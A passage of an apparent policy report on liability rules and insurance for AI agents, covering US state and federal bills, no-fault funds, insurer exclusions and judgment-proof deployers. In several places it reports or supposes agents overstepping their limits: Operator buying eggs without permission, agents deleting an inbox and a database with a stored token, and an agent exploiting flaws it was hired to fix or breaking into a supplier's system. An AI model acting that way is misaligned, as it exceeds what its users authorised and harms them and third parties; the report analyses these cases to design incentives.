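California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars one defense rather than changing the whole liability system. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar defense when it called its chatbot a separate entity.

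The law applies to whatever harms the victim could already sue over, and it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The software firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in, that a login limit wouldn't have stopped it, or that the hotel's manager was mostly to blame. The firms can still indemnify each other.

AB 316 removes a possible incentive to have no gate, though it doesn't favour any particular one. If autonomy were a defence, a company could improve its position in court by supervising its agent less. California companies now gain nothing by arguing that an agent acted autonomously, although a user who gave vague instructions may still look less blameworthy than one who chose each step.

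Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced an earlier AI act, applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision and someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination law. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the developer and the deployer are each liable according to their share of the fault. A recruitment software vendor such as Workday could therefore have to pay alongside the employers that use its product.

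When the law divides fault between them, the vendor has some reason to test for bias, and the employer has some reason to review rejections before sending them. But each has less reason to do so than if it were liable for all the damages. An indemnity that makes the employer pay the vendor's share would weaken the vendor's incentive further, so dividing fault works best when the law also restricts such indemnities.

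### Washington turns to lawsuits

The Trump administration took up liability in the autumn of 2026 as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better. Trump also wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of control. On 9 October a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences.

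Nobody knows who would have to pay under this approach. Legal experts told Eastland that existing product liability and cybersecurity law may be too weak, and that there are few precedents on how careful companies must be. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, said it was unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. A company that doesn't know whether it will have to pay has less reason to add an expensive gate than one that knows it will. The task force's demand is clearer, but it concerns what a developer does after an incident. Companies can also still use contracts to shift losses.

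Liability for fault has advantages over detailed rules. A legislature doesn't have to guess which gate an agent will need in two years, and a court can consider everything a company knew. Haykel, like Herbosch, thinks liability should fall more on developers.

But American law can leave even a slightly careless victim with nothing. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator, then experimental, to help him with groceries. It spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built it to ask before irreversible actions. Fowler had logged it into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia would bar him from recovering anything if a jury found him 1% at fault. Ten other states would bar him at 50% fault, and 23 at 51%. In another 12, he could recover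 whatever share of the loss wasn't his fault.

Haykel suggests that courts presume a developer liable if the victim shows that the developer's agent harmed them by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had met the applicable standards or, where none existed, had kept reasonable safeguards in place. The proposal resembles the European presumptions, but a careful developer would still avoid liability. It would also encourage developers to adopt gates that are easy to document, whether or not they prevent much harm.

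In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a more ambitious liability bill, the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would stop a developer from relying on a $100 cap. It would put more pressure on the model's design and default settings than on the permissions each deployer chooses.

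Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents unless businesses could manage and insure the risk. They propose registering each agent to a legal person and checking its actions against legal limits as it works. They expect courts to struggle even to trace which company should pay without a system like this. Their concern is strongest for agents that work across several companies. The risk is much easier to manage for a hotel running one purchasing agent with a $500 spending limit.

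### Immunity in return for safeguards

Other American bills would protect developers that meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, covers AI used by licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Developers would be immune from liability for the AI's errors if they published detailed documentation, including known failures, and kept it up to date. The professional would then be liable for harm to patients or clients. Developers would lose their immunity if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

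California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit and certify AI developers. Certification would give developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, would shield developers of the most powerful models from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

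The case for such bills is that fear of lawsuits makes companies secretive, that an audit can find a problem before anyone is hurt, and that a certificate can change faster than case law. Another advantage of the RISE Act is that it makes informed users pay for harm, as Herbosch recommends. If an engineer learned from the developer's documentation that an agent often misread one kind of drawing, the engineer could add a gate by checking those drawings before anyone built from them.

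Whether a liability shield leads the developer to add an approval step depends on what the developer must do to qualify. In the earlier intrusion example, the harm costs $20,000 a year on average without an approval step and $5,000 with it. A fully liable developer would add the step, which costs $9,000. If it could earn immunity by publishing a safety report that costs $500 per customer, it would publish the report and avoid the $20,000. It would then leave out the approval step, because the step would no longer save it anything.

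If the law instead required the approval step as the condition of immunity, the developer would spend $9,000 to avoid $20,000, even if the step hardly worked. If managers approved dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, the developer would still earn full immunity. It would have no financial reason to add a more effective automated check unless the law required that too. Immunity conditions can therefore lead companies to add real checks, but only the ones the law requires, and they can stop a company from looking for better ones.

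Audits might solve this by testing how well a safeguard works. Haykel doubts that SB 813 would produce strict audits, because the private organisations would depend on developers for customers and might compete to be lenient. Even a good audit could be outdated within weeks. The attorney general could revoke a lax organisation's licence but might not know enough to recognise the problem. OpenAI had cleared Operator for limited release before its safeguard failed, so even a company with excellent engineers can misjudge its own agent. Certification is also voluntary, so the riskiest developers could stay out.

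Haykel describes narrower protections. The law could cap the damages a certified developer owes instead of abolishing them, but a $300,000 cap would reduce the developer's saving from the approval step to $4,500, half of what the step costs. Strangers would be better off if the developer were immune only to suits by customers, who chose the agent and can bargain over its terms. The other hotels could still sue for their $1,000,000, so the approval step would keep its full value to the developer.

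The current Congress and Illinois legislature end in January 2027. Bills still pending then will lapse and need new sponsors or reintroduction.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

A no-fault fund would pay victims whether or not anyone had been careless. America's vaccine injury programme, which the industry pays for, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and 12 states have no-fault car insurance. Administrators of a fund for AI agents would only have to check that a loss had occurred and fell into a covered category. The fund could compensate the shopper with the espresso machine or the hotel that lost its towels, both of whom the European directive leaves out. Companies could also predict its costs more easily than those of lawsuits.

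The fund's weakness is that it gives each developer little reason to prevent harm. Suppose 1,000 similar developers share its costs equally. If one spends $9,000 on an approval step that cuts the fund's expected payments by $15,000 a year, its own contribution falls by only $15. It will skip the step unless contributions depend on each company's own record, as they do for some employers under workers' compensation. Such contributions are hard to set when there is little data on how often agents fail and when failures vary as much as a deleted database and a mistaken purchase.

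A voluntary fund could also lose its safest members. If half the developers each have an expected loss of $5,000 and the other half $20,000, an equal contribution would be $12,500. The safer developers would save money by leaving, and the contribution for those who remained would rise to $20,000. Compulsory membership would prevent this, but the safer developers would then subsidise the others.

Haykel therefore suggests starting with a narrow field, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents above a minimum amount, and collecting reports of failures and using them to set better prices. Courts could still handle serious injuries, as they do under no-fault car insurance. Another model is America's oil spill fund, which can pay victims first when a polluter can't or won't, and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar fund for agents could refund the shopper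 within weeks and pursue the company whose missing spending limit let the agent buy a $900 machine.

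## How insurers price, exclude and condition cover for agents

A company that worries about its agents' mistakes can already buy insurance to spread the cost. Liability cover pays outsiders the company has harmed, such as the other hotels, and first-party cover pays for the company's own losses, such as rebuilding a database. Insurance can weaken the company's reason to limit its agents or leave it intact, depending largely on whether the insurer can find out which limits are in place.

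### What a premium does to the approval step

Suppose the software firm has to pay for every intrusion its purchasing agent causes, and it insures itself in full. The approval step costs $9,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 intrusion from 2% to 0.5%. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair yearly premium is $20,000 without the step and $5,000 with it. An insurer that can check whether the step is on can offer both prices. The firm then pays for the step, as it would without insurance, because spending $9,000 saves it $15,000 in premiums.

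An insurer that can't check whether a firm has added the step has to charge the same premium either way. The firm saves nothing by adding it, so it leaves the step out, and the insurer, expecting this, charges $20,000. This is moral hazard, and it hurts the firm itself, which would pay $14,000 in all if it could prove that the step was on.

Insurers can reduce the problem by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Under a deductible, the customer pays the first part of any loss. As with the developer's liability cap, the deductible would have to reach $600,000 before the approval step paid for itself. Few firms would want such a policy. A limit on what the insurer pays can work better. If the policy pays at most $250,000, the firm bears the other $750,000 of an intrusion and saves $11,250 a year by adding the step, even at a flat premium. (It has to be able to pay $750,000, of course.)

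A premium discount has to be large to have the same effect. Ten per cent off a $20,000 premium saves $2,000, which wouldn't cover even the $3,000 cost of the list of permitted websites.

The insurer could also take the firm's word that the step is on, charge $5,000, and refuse to pay if it finds after a loss that the step was off. A firm that lies saves $9,000 a year in staff time. If the insurer always found out, the firm would bear the full expected loss of $20,000 a year, so lying pays only if the insurer would find out less than 45% of the time. Reading an agent's logs after a loss is probably much cheaper than inspecting every customer beforehand. The step saves a net $6,000 a year, so an inspection that costs more than that isn't worthwhile for one hotel's agent, though it may be for a firm that runs 1,000 agents with the same settings.

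Insurers also have a financial reason to care whether an approval step works. If managers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the step would prevent $2,720 of harm a year, and an insurer that cut the premium by $15,000 for it would lose more than $12,000 a year on each customer. A legislature that grants immunity in return for the same step does not bear that loss if the step fails.

### Too few losses to set a price

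To offer the two premiums, an insurer needs to know the two probabilities, which it can hardly estimate at present. Companies rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the insurer Allianz, but AI doesn't make the top 20 in insurance claims, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Allianz says many AI losses appear under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, because most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. The head of its AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but without that tracking, insurers can't tell how many AI losses they have missed.

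The best public figures come from a September 2026 report by Romanosky and Robinson of RAND, a research organisation. They reviewed databases of incidents and lawsuits involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 599 of the 713 incidents (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, while 150 of the 249 lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

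An insurer can learn little about purchasing agents from either group. Most of the incidents involve false or faked content, and most of the lawsuits are against developers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) points out that businesses that deploy AI rarely appear in the data so far. Deployers can still suffer losses that the data misses. A hotel with 3,600 surplus towels, for example, has no reason to report them to a public database and usually has nobody to sue.

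Even a careful insurer with its own records would need many customers to learn how much an approval step reduces intrusions. Suppose it covers 100 agents with the step and 100 without. It should expect two intrusions a year in the group without the step and one every two years in the group with it. But in about 13% of years the group without the step would have no intrusions, and in about 39% of years the group with it would have at least one. A clear answer could take several years, and by then developers would have replaced the models.

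Insurers could learn from what agents do, as well as from the rare occasions when they cause a loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing agent risk from records of agents' actions. For example, an insurer could count how often an agent tried to log in somewhere new, which happens far more often than a successful break-in. But the records are often poor. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the Casualty Actuarial Society describes an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why, and the agent might have acted differently if run again.

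Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Gregory Allen, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 144 market participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market. The association found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Some insurers have begun to ask customers directly. Beazley's underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, now ask customers structured questions about AI governance before offering cover. A questionnaire costs little, but the answers describe the customer's settings on one day, and an administrator can change an agent's permissions the next day.

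### Losses without a hacker

Cyber insurance may not pay when an AI agent damages a computer system, though many companies would expect it to. These policies cover costs such as ransom payments, lost business, system recovery and legal fees, but most require a particular security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee's unauthorised access to data. An agent can cause the same damage using access its owner deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No conventional hacker is involved, and the agent's access may have been authorised when it began.

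*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with the PocketOS deletion, which raises the same difficulty. The agent used a valid token that PocketOS had created and stored, so an insurer could argue that nobody had broken in. PocketOS could reply that it had never authorised anyone to use that token to delete data. The answer might depend on how the policy defines "user". Allen cites advice to security chiefs to check this definition in their cyber and technology policies, because if it includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

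When the hotel's agent breaks into the wholesaler's order system, this is an ordinary outside intrusion for the wholesaler, so its own cyber policy would probably pay. The wholesaler's insurer might then try to recover the money from the software firm, which would need liability cover. The hotel that receives 4,000 towels instead of 400 has had no security event. Cyber insurance is therefore more likely to help a business harmed by someone else's agent than one whose own agent made an expensive mistake.

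In August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, a cyber policy still covers the losses, because AI makes existing risks worse without creating a fundamentally new one. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new risks emerged. But Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single model's failure causes losses at many companies at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision on its own, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

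AXA XL, another large insurer, has described four kinds of AI loss: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that each involves different policies, but that AXA XL didn't specify which. A business would have to compare several contracts to find out whether any covered its agent.

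### The exclusions of 2026

General liability policies, which most businesses carry to cover injuries and property damage to others, are changing faster than cyber policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Verisk defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition probably covers agents too, because an agent's model produces text or code before the agent acts.

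| Exclusion | Date | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | January 2026 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | January 2026 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | January 2026 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate product liability cover |
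| W.R. Berkley's own wording | Reported November 2025 | Claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI |
| Verisk, agentic AI | In drafting, July 2026 | Not yet settled |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as libel. The Verisk forms would matter a lot if an agent ordered the wrong food for a care home and made residents ill. They make little difference to the hotel that lost its towels, because a policy for injury and property damage wouldn't normally pay for a purely financial loss even without them.

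Berkley's exclusion is much broader. Allen argues that because it applies to alleged as well as actual use of AI, a claimant's lawyer could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. According to Hinton, it also applies to AI supplied by vendors, employee training and public statements about AI. A company could hardly avoid the exclusion by adding an approval step. Because an exclusion for all AI treats careful and careless customers alike, it doesn't encourage them to set spending limits for their agents, as an exclusion only for agents without limits would.

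More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Insurers that file for an exclusion don't always use it. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how many insurers had adopted the Verisk forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) in July that she expected rapid adoption, but that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be or which policies would contain them. The extent of the exclusions may become clear only as companies renew their policies.

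### Excluding or clarifying

People in the industry disagree about how far cyber insurers are withdrawing. Greg Eskins of Marsh, a large insurance broker, told Reuters in August that underwriters saw the need to keep offering cover for these events. The Reuters report concluded that most were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. Phillips (2026) argues in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that many insurers are choosing either blanket exclusions or complete silence on AI. He warns that an insurer with a broad exclusion could reject a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if the main cause was a human error that the policy normally covers.

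Some of this disagreement comes from mixing up types of policy. The Verisk exclusions are for general liability, and the count of 60 filings doesn't show that cyber insurers in particular are cutting back cover. Marsh also makes money by arranging insurance, so it benefits from keeping cover broad and customers confident. Its chief executive, John Doyle, was less relaxed by October, when he warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

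Silent cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI, is probably more common than either exclusion or clarification. RAND's researchers found that the largest group of insurers offered silent cover, although they identified this group by elimination. A July report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is under silent cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* lists cyber, general liability, directors' liability and technology policies among those affected. AIUC benefits if insurers and customers find this alarming, because it sells an alternative to silent cover, but its estimate points in the same direction as RAND's finding.

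### When the loss comes back to the deployer

An exclusion shifts the loss back to the policyholder, often the deployer. If the software firm learns its insurer will no longer pay for intrusions, it again has good reason to add the approval step. It might instead stop offering automatic orders or look for another insurer.

All this requires the firm to notice the new wording. If nobody reads it in the renewal document, the firm will go on behaving as if it were insured until an insurer refuses a claim. Silent cover has a similar effect, because the customer assumes the policy will pay, while the insurer hasn't charged for the risk or asked about the agent. Neither has acted to prevent the loss, and a court may later decide which of them bears it.

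In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Allen cites this as an example of what happens when someone tests silent cover in court. He recommends a deadline for insurers to state, policy by policy, whether they cover AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks from 2020. It led to some new exclusions, but customers could see them and buy separate cover. A statement about AI cover might also prompt a company deploying an agent to review the agent's permissions.

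Customers may not rush to buy that cover until there are real losses, according to the head of CRC Specialty, an American insurance distributor (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, however, more than 90% said they needed AI cover. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their answers did not commit them to buying it.

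### Specialist cover and what it requires

A few companies sell insurance written specifically for AI. What they check before or during the policy varies a good deal.

| Seller | What the cover pays for | What the seller checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model whose accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target | The model's measured performance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Outside evaluations and certificates |
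| AIUC | Losses caused by agents | Certification against its AIUC-1 standard, with quarterly outside evaluations |
| Testudo | Claims over generative AI outputs | No "invasive, time-consuming audits" |

Munich Re's arrangement makes the customer's loss easy to define, but it sets a condition on how well the system performs rather than requiring specific safeguards. It works like the software firm's promise that at most one order in 200 would be wrong, and gives nobody a particular reason to restrict logins.

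In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, Armilla claims that its underwriting rewards prevention because its terms and prices reflect evidence from outside assessments. The standards it considers include ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A hotel chain could have excellent committees and documents for managing AI and still set no spending limit for its AI purchasing agent.

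AIUC comes closer to making safeguards for agents a condition of cover. Fortune (2025) described its plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. A customer must pass an audit against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of agents, and outside evaluators repeat their checks every quarter. The repeat checks should catch a customer that switches off an approval step after buying the policy, though possibly three months late. They can't guarantee that a manager reads the requests for approval.

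Harbor, a San Francisco startup that had raised $10 million by October, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is only a seller's plan so far. If it worked, the insurer paying for harm would also decide which actions to block, and could adjust those decisions as it learned. But like a fully liable developer, it wouldn't compensate customers for time lost to blocked actions, so it could easily block too much unless customers could leave.

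Cover of this kind is still modest, with Armilla offering up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. That is ample for the hotels' $1,000,000 intrusion but far too little for a developer. AXA XL sells an AI addition to its cyber policy, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which excludes businesses that use somebody else's. An underwriter can inspect a company's own model much more easily than one it rents. For a rented model, it would be more useful to inspect the permissions, which the deployer controls.

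Nobody can yet show from insurance claims that certified or monitored agents cause smaller losses, because the comparison needs losses in both groups and Doyle described claims so far as very limited. Sellers instead argue from history. In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC staff argue that insurers profit from measuring and reducing risk, so their interests match the public's. Trout (2026) makes a similar case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He now works for AIUC but did the research before joining.

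Insurers have promoted safety in some industries. In Philadelphia in the 1700s, fire insurers encouraged brick buildings and improved firefighters' equipment, and insurers later paid for standards for electrical goods. After the Second World War, car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, according to Trout's article for LawAI. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, but roads, medicine, drink-driving laws and regulators also contributed. Fires and crashes were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked.

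### Whether insurers make good regulators

Allen wants governments to help build this market. He regards insurance as the most important regulator of AI deployment in America, and complains that insurers now regulate by withdrawing cover. He argues that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. His paper cites a Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed outright on three of nine tests of insurability, including the size of the largest possible loss and how much insurers can see of their customers' AI.

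The argument that businesses won't act without insurance is so far less plausible for AI than for shipping or construction, where customers and ports demand proof of cover. Phillips cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations regularly use AI, and few of them can have specific cover for it. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, both scholars of insurance law, also think the alarm is excessive. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they point out that existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and predict that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

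Allen worries mainly that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but exclusions can also encourage deployers to add gates. A deployer that can pay its debts and knows it is uninsured has the full $15,000 incentive to add the approval step, while one with generous cover at a flat premium has none. More insurance leads to better limits on agents only if insurers check what their customers do.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed as a regulator, as Allen acknowledges. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, still recommends that insurers make sound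 AI management a condition of full cover.

Careful insurers may lose business to careless ones, partly because large losses are rare. Cover from an insurer that requires the approval step costs the software firm $14,000 a year, including the cost of the step. A rival that asks no questions charges $10,000, although its expected claims on that policy are $20,000 a year. With 20 such customers, the rival has about a two-in-three chance of having no claims in a given year, so it may take customers from the careful insurer for some time before it becomes obvious that it is charging too little.

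Allen answers that cyber insurers lacked the information and standards they needed, and that governments could supply these for AI from the start. He first proposes a database of AI incidents at NIST, the American standards agency. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some legal protection in return, and a law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The database would be modelled on an aviation scheme that has collected reports of near misses since 1976 and receives tens of thousands a year. Recording near misses would help make up for the small number of successful attacks, because an agent probably attempts many intrusions for each one that succeeds. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised incident data, so the proposal doesn't depend on trusting insurers.

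He also wants state and federal officials to agree how broad exclusions should be before Verisk finishes its wording for agents. A third proposal, federal money to back insurers against catastrophic losses, would come later. The fourth is to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers don't each have to inspect them. A Connecticut law creates a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations from July 2027. Courts there will treat verification as some evidence in a deployment's favour. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable for the harms the verification covered.

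Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this verification model, paid for Allen's research. Like Haykel, Weil worries that auditors who depend on developers' fees will be lenient, and he compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that states will license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules don't remove the problem, since a strict verifier can still lose clients to a lenient one. His better answer is that an insurer relying on a certificate still has its own money at stake. An insurer that accepted worthless certificates would lose money once claims started to arrive.

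## When the harm is larger than the liable party can pay

Many businesses that run agents have no insurance for an agent's mistakes and could not pay $1,000,000 themselves. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful that person is.

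### A deployer with $300,000

Suppose the software firm behind the hotel's purchasing agent has assets of $300,000 and no insurance. After a $1,000,000 intrusion, the other hotels could take everything it owns and still be $700,000 short. The approval step makes that outcome 1.5 percentage points less likely, so it saves the firm

1.5% × $300,000 = $4,500 a year

The step costs $9,000, so the firm leaves it out. The table gives the yearly saving for firms of different sizes.

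| Firm's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if a careless firm owes for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,500: does not add the step | $2,000: does not |
| $300,000 | $4,500: does not | $6,000: does not |
| $500,000 | $7,500: does not | $10,000: adds it |
| $700,000 | $10,500: adds it | $14,000: adds it |

Shavell found the same advantage for negligence in a general model, though Kahan's correction would remove it here too.

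A firm with few assets also has too little reason to stop using a dangerous agent. Without the step, the agent costs other hotels an average of $20,000 a year but costs the firm only $6,000, so the firm will keep running it for a profit of $10,000. Shavell's example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, partly because it has only $100 million to lose.

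The problem gets worse if the firm adds agents without adding assets, because the same $300,000 has to cover the harm from all of them. With 100 agents, the firm has an 87% chance of at least one intrusion in a year, and adding the step to every agent would cut that to 39%. The firm would save about $1,420 per agent, but the step costs $9,000 per agent.

### Why agents may end up in thinly funded companies

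A richer firm can put itself in the same position on purpose. If it has $5 million and must pay for every intrusion, it will add the step, and its total cost, including the remaining risk, will be $14,000 a year. If it runs the agent through a subsidiary that owns $300,000, the cost falls to $6,000, because shareholders, including parent companies, normally lose only what they put in. A firm can also borrow against its assets and pay the cash to its owners, since secured lenders generally collect before accident victims do.

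The thinly funded company can undercut a careful rival by up to $8,000 a year. Liability can therefore move agents towards the firms with the least reason to restrict them, the opposite of what we would expect if whoever pays for harm sets the limits. Customers might prefer a supplier with enough money to honour its promises, but the hotels whose deliveries are at risk don't choose the supplier.

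One remedy is to make a related party pay. Courts sometimes do this by disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the related party has assets of its own and can control what the injurer does. A parent company that chooses the agent's settings meets both conditions. An investor with 2% of the shares may have the assets but can't control those settings, such as whether the agent needs approval before it acts.

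### When the developer should pay the rest

The developer often has both money and some control. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customers do to strangers. If customers can pay in full, Hay and Spier would hold only the customers liable. Customers who must pay for the harm use the product carefully, demand a safe design and buy only as much as is worthwhile once they count the harm.

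In Hay and Spier's basic model, when customers can't pay for all the harm, it is better for them to pay what they can and for the manufacturer to pay the rest. Under that rule, the software firm would owe the first $300,000 and the developer the other $700,000. The approval step would then save the developer $10,500 a year and the firm $4,500, which adds up to the full $15,000. The developer would now have to take the other hotels into account when setting its price and designing the model.

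The firm still has too little reason to pay $9,000 for the step. Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't observe or control how customers use a product, which is true of lawnmowers. But a developer that hosts its own agent can see whether the step is on. It could offer the firm a $5,000 annual discount for keeping the step on, and both would be better off. A developer that has released its model's weights is more like a lawnmower maker, because it has less ability to see or control how customers use the model.

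The rule can drive away safe customers when some customers cause more harm than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, and one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must charge everyone $13 to cover its costs. The safe customers then leave, and the price rises to $310 for the dangerous ones who remain. Similarly, a developer that charged every hotel the same price could lose the hotels whose agents only draft orders. It can avoid this by charging more for agents that log in to new systems by themselves.

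Differences in customers' wealth cause another problem, because a developer can charge less to customers who will pay for their own accidents. Poor customers therefore have a reason to pose as rich ones. In Hay and Spier's model, sellers respond by making the version for rich customers so safe and expensive that poor customers don't want it. A rich customer, such as a hotel chain, could then end up paying for safeguards it doesn't need. Hay and Spier conclude that leaving liability with customers alone is better when few of them are insolvent. Developers could perhaps tell rich business customers from poor ones with a simple check of their accounts or insurance.

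Individual users are the most likely to be unable to pay, and some of them mean to do harm. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) observes that a terrorist group won't fear a lawsuit, which raises the question of whether the developer should pay for the misuse. Hay and Spier's model also covers deliberate harm, but American courts have traditionally refused to hold manufacturers liable for harm that users cause on purpose. Hay and Spier also ask where responsibility would end. The Oklahoma City bomber used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck to kill 168 people, and it isn't obvious that all three suppliers should have paid, or that a cloud host should pay when someone misuses an agent it runs.

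### What the developers could pay

Leading developers can pay far more than most of their customers, but little of that money would come from insurers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Dey's summary of the report for Reuters, another source said the figure was much lower, and all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses from lawsuits. Aon's head of cyber risk said insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

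OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money to cover claims, perhaps in a captive (an insurance company owned by the business it insures). Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors and Anthropic $32 billion. Self-insurance gives a developer more reason to gate its agents than an outside policy with a flat premium does, because the developer pays every claim with its own money. It doesn't increase the total available to victims, though it may stop the developer from spending the money on something else.

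A year later, in the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its current insurance might not provide sufficient cover for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

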